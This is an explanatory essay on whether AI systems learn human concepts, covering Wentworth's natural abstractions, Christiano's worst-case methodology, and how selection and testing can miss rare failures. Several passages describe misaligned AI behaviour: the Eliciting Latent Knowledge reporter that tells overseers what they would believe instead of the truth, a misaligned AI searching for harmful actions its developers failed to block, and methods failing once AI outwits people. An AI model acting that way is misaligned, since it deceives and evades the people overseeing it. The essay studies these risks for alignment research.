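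Yudkowsky added that the main disagreement might be about whether machine learning can reliably make an AI pursue the translated concept, even if a short translation exists. He doubts that it can. Wentworth agreed that ordinary training can't, and said he hopes to rely on other techniques, such as finding the part of a system that searches for plans and giving it a new target. So both think shared concepts are not enough to make a system safe.

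### Agreement among machines

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* divides concepts differently. It predicts lasting agreement on things people perceive, such as dogs and tables, because there may be no better way to tell what counts as a dog than by the features people use. It predicts that advanced systems will replace our theoretical concepts, as people replaced those of ancient Greek physics, and will invent many specialised concepts for their own purposes, much as the concept of a pawn is useful only to chess players.

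This conflicts with Yudkowsky's guess about electrons, though both could be partly right. Engineers still use Newton's laws to calculate the load on a bridge, although relativity is the deeper theory. An advanced AI might likewise have a better account of matter but keep "electron" as an approximation if it still saves work.

If better concepts exist, powerful systems may all find them. One participant in the exchange about Wentworth's post expects this, predicting that very powerful AIs will model the world similarly to one another but differently from us. In the notation used for the four readings, A ≈ B would hold for almost every pair of machines, but A ≈ H would fail for almost every machine.

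An engineer would then gain nothing by training her network again, because every new run would lack the same human concept.

Wentworth's view that weaker systems use a subset of the natural abstractions suggests a milder outcome, in which powerful AIs have our concepts and many others. The AlphaZero study fits this, since four grandmasters improved after studying the network's concepts. Their improvement shows that people could learn from a stronger system, but it isn't evidence that the system had kept all of the grandmasters' concepts.

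### What selection does to a rare failure

Suppose that a training method does produce the concept "person" in 99% of runs. A developer who trains 100 independent networks gets at least one without it with probability

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The probability that she then uses such a network depends on how she chooses. If she picks at random, it is still 1%, however many networks she trains. If networks without the concept always score higher, she picks one whenever at least one of the 100 lacks the concept, which happens 63% of the time. If they always score lower, she picks one only if all 100 lack the concept, which has probability 10^−200.

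Real criteria fall between these extremes. For an illustrative calculation, suppose that the scores of both kinds of network follow bell curves with the same spread, and that the developer keeps the network with the highest score:

| Average score of networks without the concept | Best of 100 lacks it | Best of 10,000 lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation higher | 8% | 24% |
| The same | 1% | 1% |
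| One standard deviation lower | 0.05% | 0.01% |

Selection makes a rare failure common only if the criterion favours it, and in that case a larger search makes the failure more likely. If the task requires the human concept, selection helps, because a delivery robot that can't tell people from parcels will do badly in trials. The danger comes from scores that reward a substitute for the concept. For example, selecting among the orbit networks of Liu and colleagues for accuracy would favour Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces. That substitution is harmless because each can be translated into the other, but a developer can't assume this will always be true.

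Testing for the concept directly also helps. If a test rejects 90% of the networks that lack "person" and none of the others, the share without it falls from 1% of all networks to about 0.1% of those that pass. But if the developer then trains networks to pass the test, some may learn to pass without acquiring the concept, and the 90% rejection rate no longer applies.

The draws may also not be independent, because networks from one laboratory share their data and architecture. If the 1% is the chance that a whole training method leaves the concept out, then the developer's 100 networks either all have the concept or all lack it, and choosing among them doesn't affect the chance of ending up with one that lacks it.

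*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* draws a related distinction between gradient descent and a misaligned AI. Gradient descent does not search for dangerous networks, so training is safer if such networks are rare among those it can produce. A misaligned AI does search for harmful actions that its developers have missed. Blocking most of these actions gains the developers little, because the AI will look for the ones that remain.

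The same is true of mismatches between concepts. Suppose an AI's idea of a "healthy patient" matches the human one in all but one in a million situations. A nurse who uses the AI to summarise records may never encounter a mismatch. A planner that compares a billion treatments, chosen without regard to where the two concepts differ, will encounter about a thousand mismatches. If one of those treatments scores highest, perhaps because a drug produces perfect test results in a dying patient, the planner will recommend it.

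### Exceptions that tests may miss

Many exceptions should be easy to notice, because a network that lacks a concept will usually fail at tasks that need it, and users will report the failures. Exceptions are harder to notice when the network's answers are right wherever people can check them.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes such a case. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions. The developers add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on simple cases, in which people can tell what happened.

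Two quite different reporters would answer all the training questions correctly. An honest one translates the predictor's variables into human concepts, while a misleading one works out what a person would believe after watching the video. They disagree only when a thief fools the camera so well that nobody can tell. The honest reporter then answers that the diamond is gone, and the misleading one answers that it is safe. Both have the same training loss, so the developers can't use it to tell which one they have.

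A preference for simple reporters might favour the honest one, but only if the translation from the predictor's concepts to ours is short. If the predictor has a variable for the diamond's location, the honest reporter just reads it. If the predictor tracks atoms, the honest reporter needs rules for which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond. The misleading reporter needs a model of human reasoning, whose length doesn't depend on the predictor's concepts. The honest reporter therefore grows longer as those concepts move further from ours, until the preference for simplicity favours the misleading one. This makes exceptions easiest to notice when the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, and harder to notice as the predictor's concepts diverge from ours, which is when the engineer most needs to notice them.

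Random testing can miss failures that are rare per input but common in wide use. If a system fails on one input in ten million, a million random tests have about a 10% chance of revealing it, but a billion uses would produce about 100 failures.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center proposes estimating such failure rates from a network's weights instead of from samples of its behaviour. He argues that samples are a fair guide to nature, which nobody has optimised to look good to us, but not to a trained network. The centre has an estimator that beats random sampling for simple networks, averaged over random weights. Trained weights are far from random, though, and he calls the work on handling their structure half-baked. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs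 and outputs. If a network's weights could end up scrambled like this, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless, so the centre wants to monitor training as the structure forms.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth suspects that he and Christiano mainly disagree about how easy it is to verify a solution, and guesses that Christiano considers it generally easy. A commenter objected that verifying a solution may be *easier* than finding one without being easy. Wentworth replied that a single hard-to-verify property is enough to cause trouble if people's survival depends on it. The same applies to concepts, since an engineer who can confirm 99 out of 100 of them still has a problem if the last one is "consent".

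### Christiano's case for planning for the worst

Christiano responds to uncertainty about what networks learn by looking for methods that don't depend on what they learn. In *My research methodology*, he describes alternating between thinking of a way to train an AI safely and trying to tell a plausible story in which that method goes badly wrong. One such story is enough for him to reject the method, even if the events in it are unlikely.

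He gives three practical reasons. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often faster than finding out how it usually behaves. Researchers can work with simple, extreme examples, because the method has to succeed there too. A method that succeeds in a very wide range of stories also has a good chance of working on future systems whose design nobody can foresee.

Christiano and colleagues add that a method that relies on people being able to outwit an AI may work until AI systems overtake people in some important skill, and then fail quickly. There may be little warning and no time to develop another method. If so, a long record of success with weaker systems would be poor evidence that the method will work on stronger ones.

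One objection to these counterexamples is that no real network would simulate physics atom by atom, as some of their learners do. Christiano agrees that real networks will be messier, but he expects them to contain pieces of simple reasoning, and he doubts that a safety method that fails on simple reasoning would work on complicated reasoning. Messiness makes it more likely that *some* part of a network has a given good property, but less likely that every part does.

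Worst-case design also excludes some imaginable learners. In one of Christiano's stories, an AI predicted everything by simulating low-level physics. He found the story inconsistent, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He then replaced that AI with one that reasons about some things in broad terms but still uses a lower-level or just alien model, and the story's original problem remained. So he asks a method to work for every learner he can't rule out, which is closer to the bounded-learner reading than to the every-learner reading.

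The main weakness of this approach is that such a method may not exist. Christiano put the chance of finding one that at least looks as if it works at 25–50%. He would also consider it a success to explain clearly why no method can work, since the explanation would show which assumptions about real networks a safety argument needs. Convergence is a natural candidate for such an assumption, so the two programmes complement each other. Wentworth's might justify excluding some of the learners that defeat Christiano's methods.

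### Which uses need which reading

People use convergence claims for different purposes, and an exception matters more for some than for others:

| Use | Reading it needs | What one exception costs |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Typical-learner, averaged over the training methods that developers may use | One case that the forecast already allowed for |
| Interpretability research | Typical-learner, for the method that produced the networks under study | Time spent looking for something that isn't there |
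| Safety guarantee | Bounded-learner, with a budget that covers the largest system anyone can build | Possibly the very harm that the guarantee should exclude |

A forecaster can allow for exceptions and for uncertainty about training methods. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that next year's training will resemble this year's, in which case 98% of networks will have a given concept. Otherwise, she expects only 60% to have it. Her forecast for a random network is 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 60%, or about 87%. She doesn't need a theorem, and she can ignore lookup tables because training has practically no chance of producing them.

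An interpretability researcher can start with even less evidence. If a method finds a concept in one network and one other network matches, she has reason enough to try the method on more networks and check each result. But she has to be careful about what she concludes. A location could be read from the taxi networks, but their choice of turns also depended on irrelevant details of the route.

A safety guarantee has to specify the concept, cover the match between machines and humans as well as the match between machines, and include a translation that people can find and run in practice. It doesn't have to cover every possible learner, because systems that nobody can build pose no danger. A claim about typical learners could be enough if the failure rate were tiny and the developer's way of choosing networks didn't make the exceptions more likely to be picked.

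Experiments alone are unlikely to establish such a rate. The 300 matching pairs suggest a failure rate below one in a hundred. Suggesting a rate below one in a million would take about three million matching pairs, each requiring two full training runs. The developer could instead verify the concept in the one system she plans to release, but she would need a test that the misleading reporter in the vault would fail.
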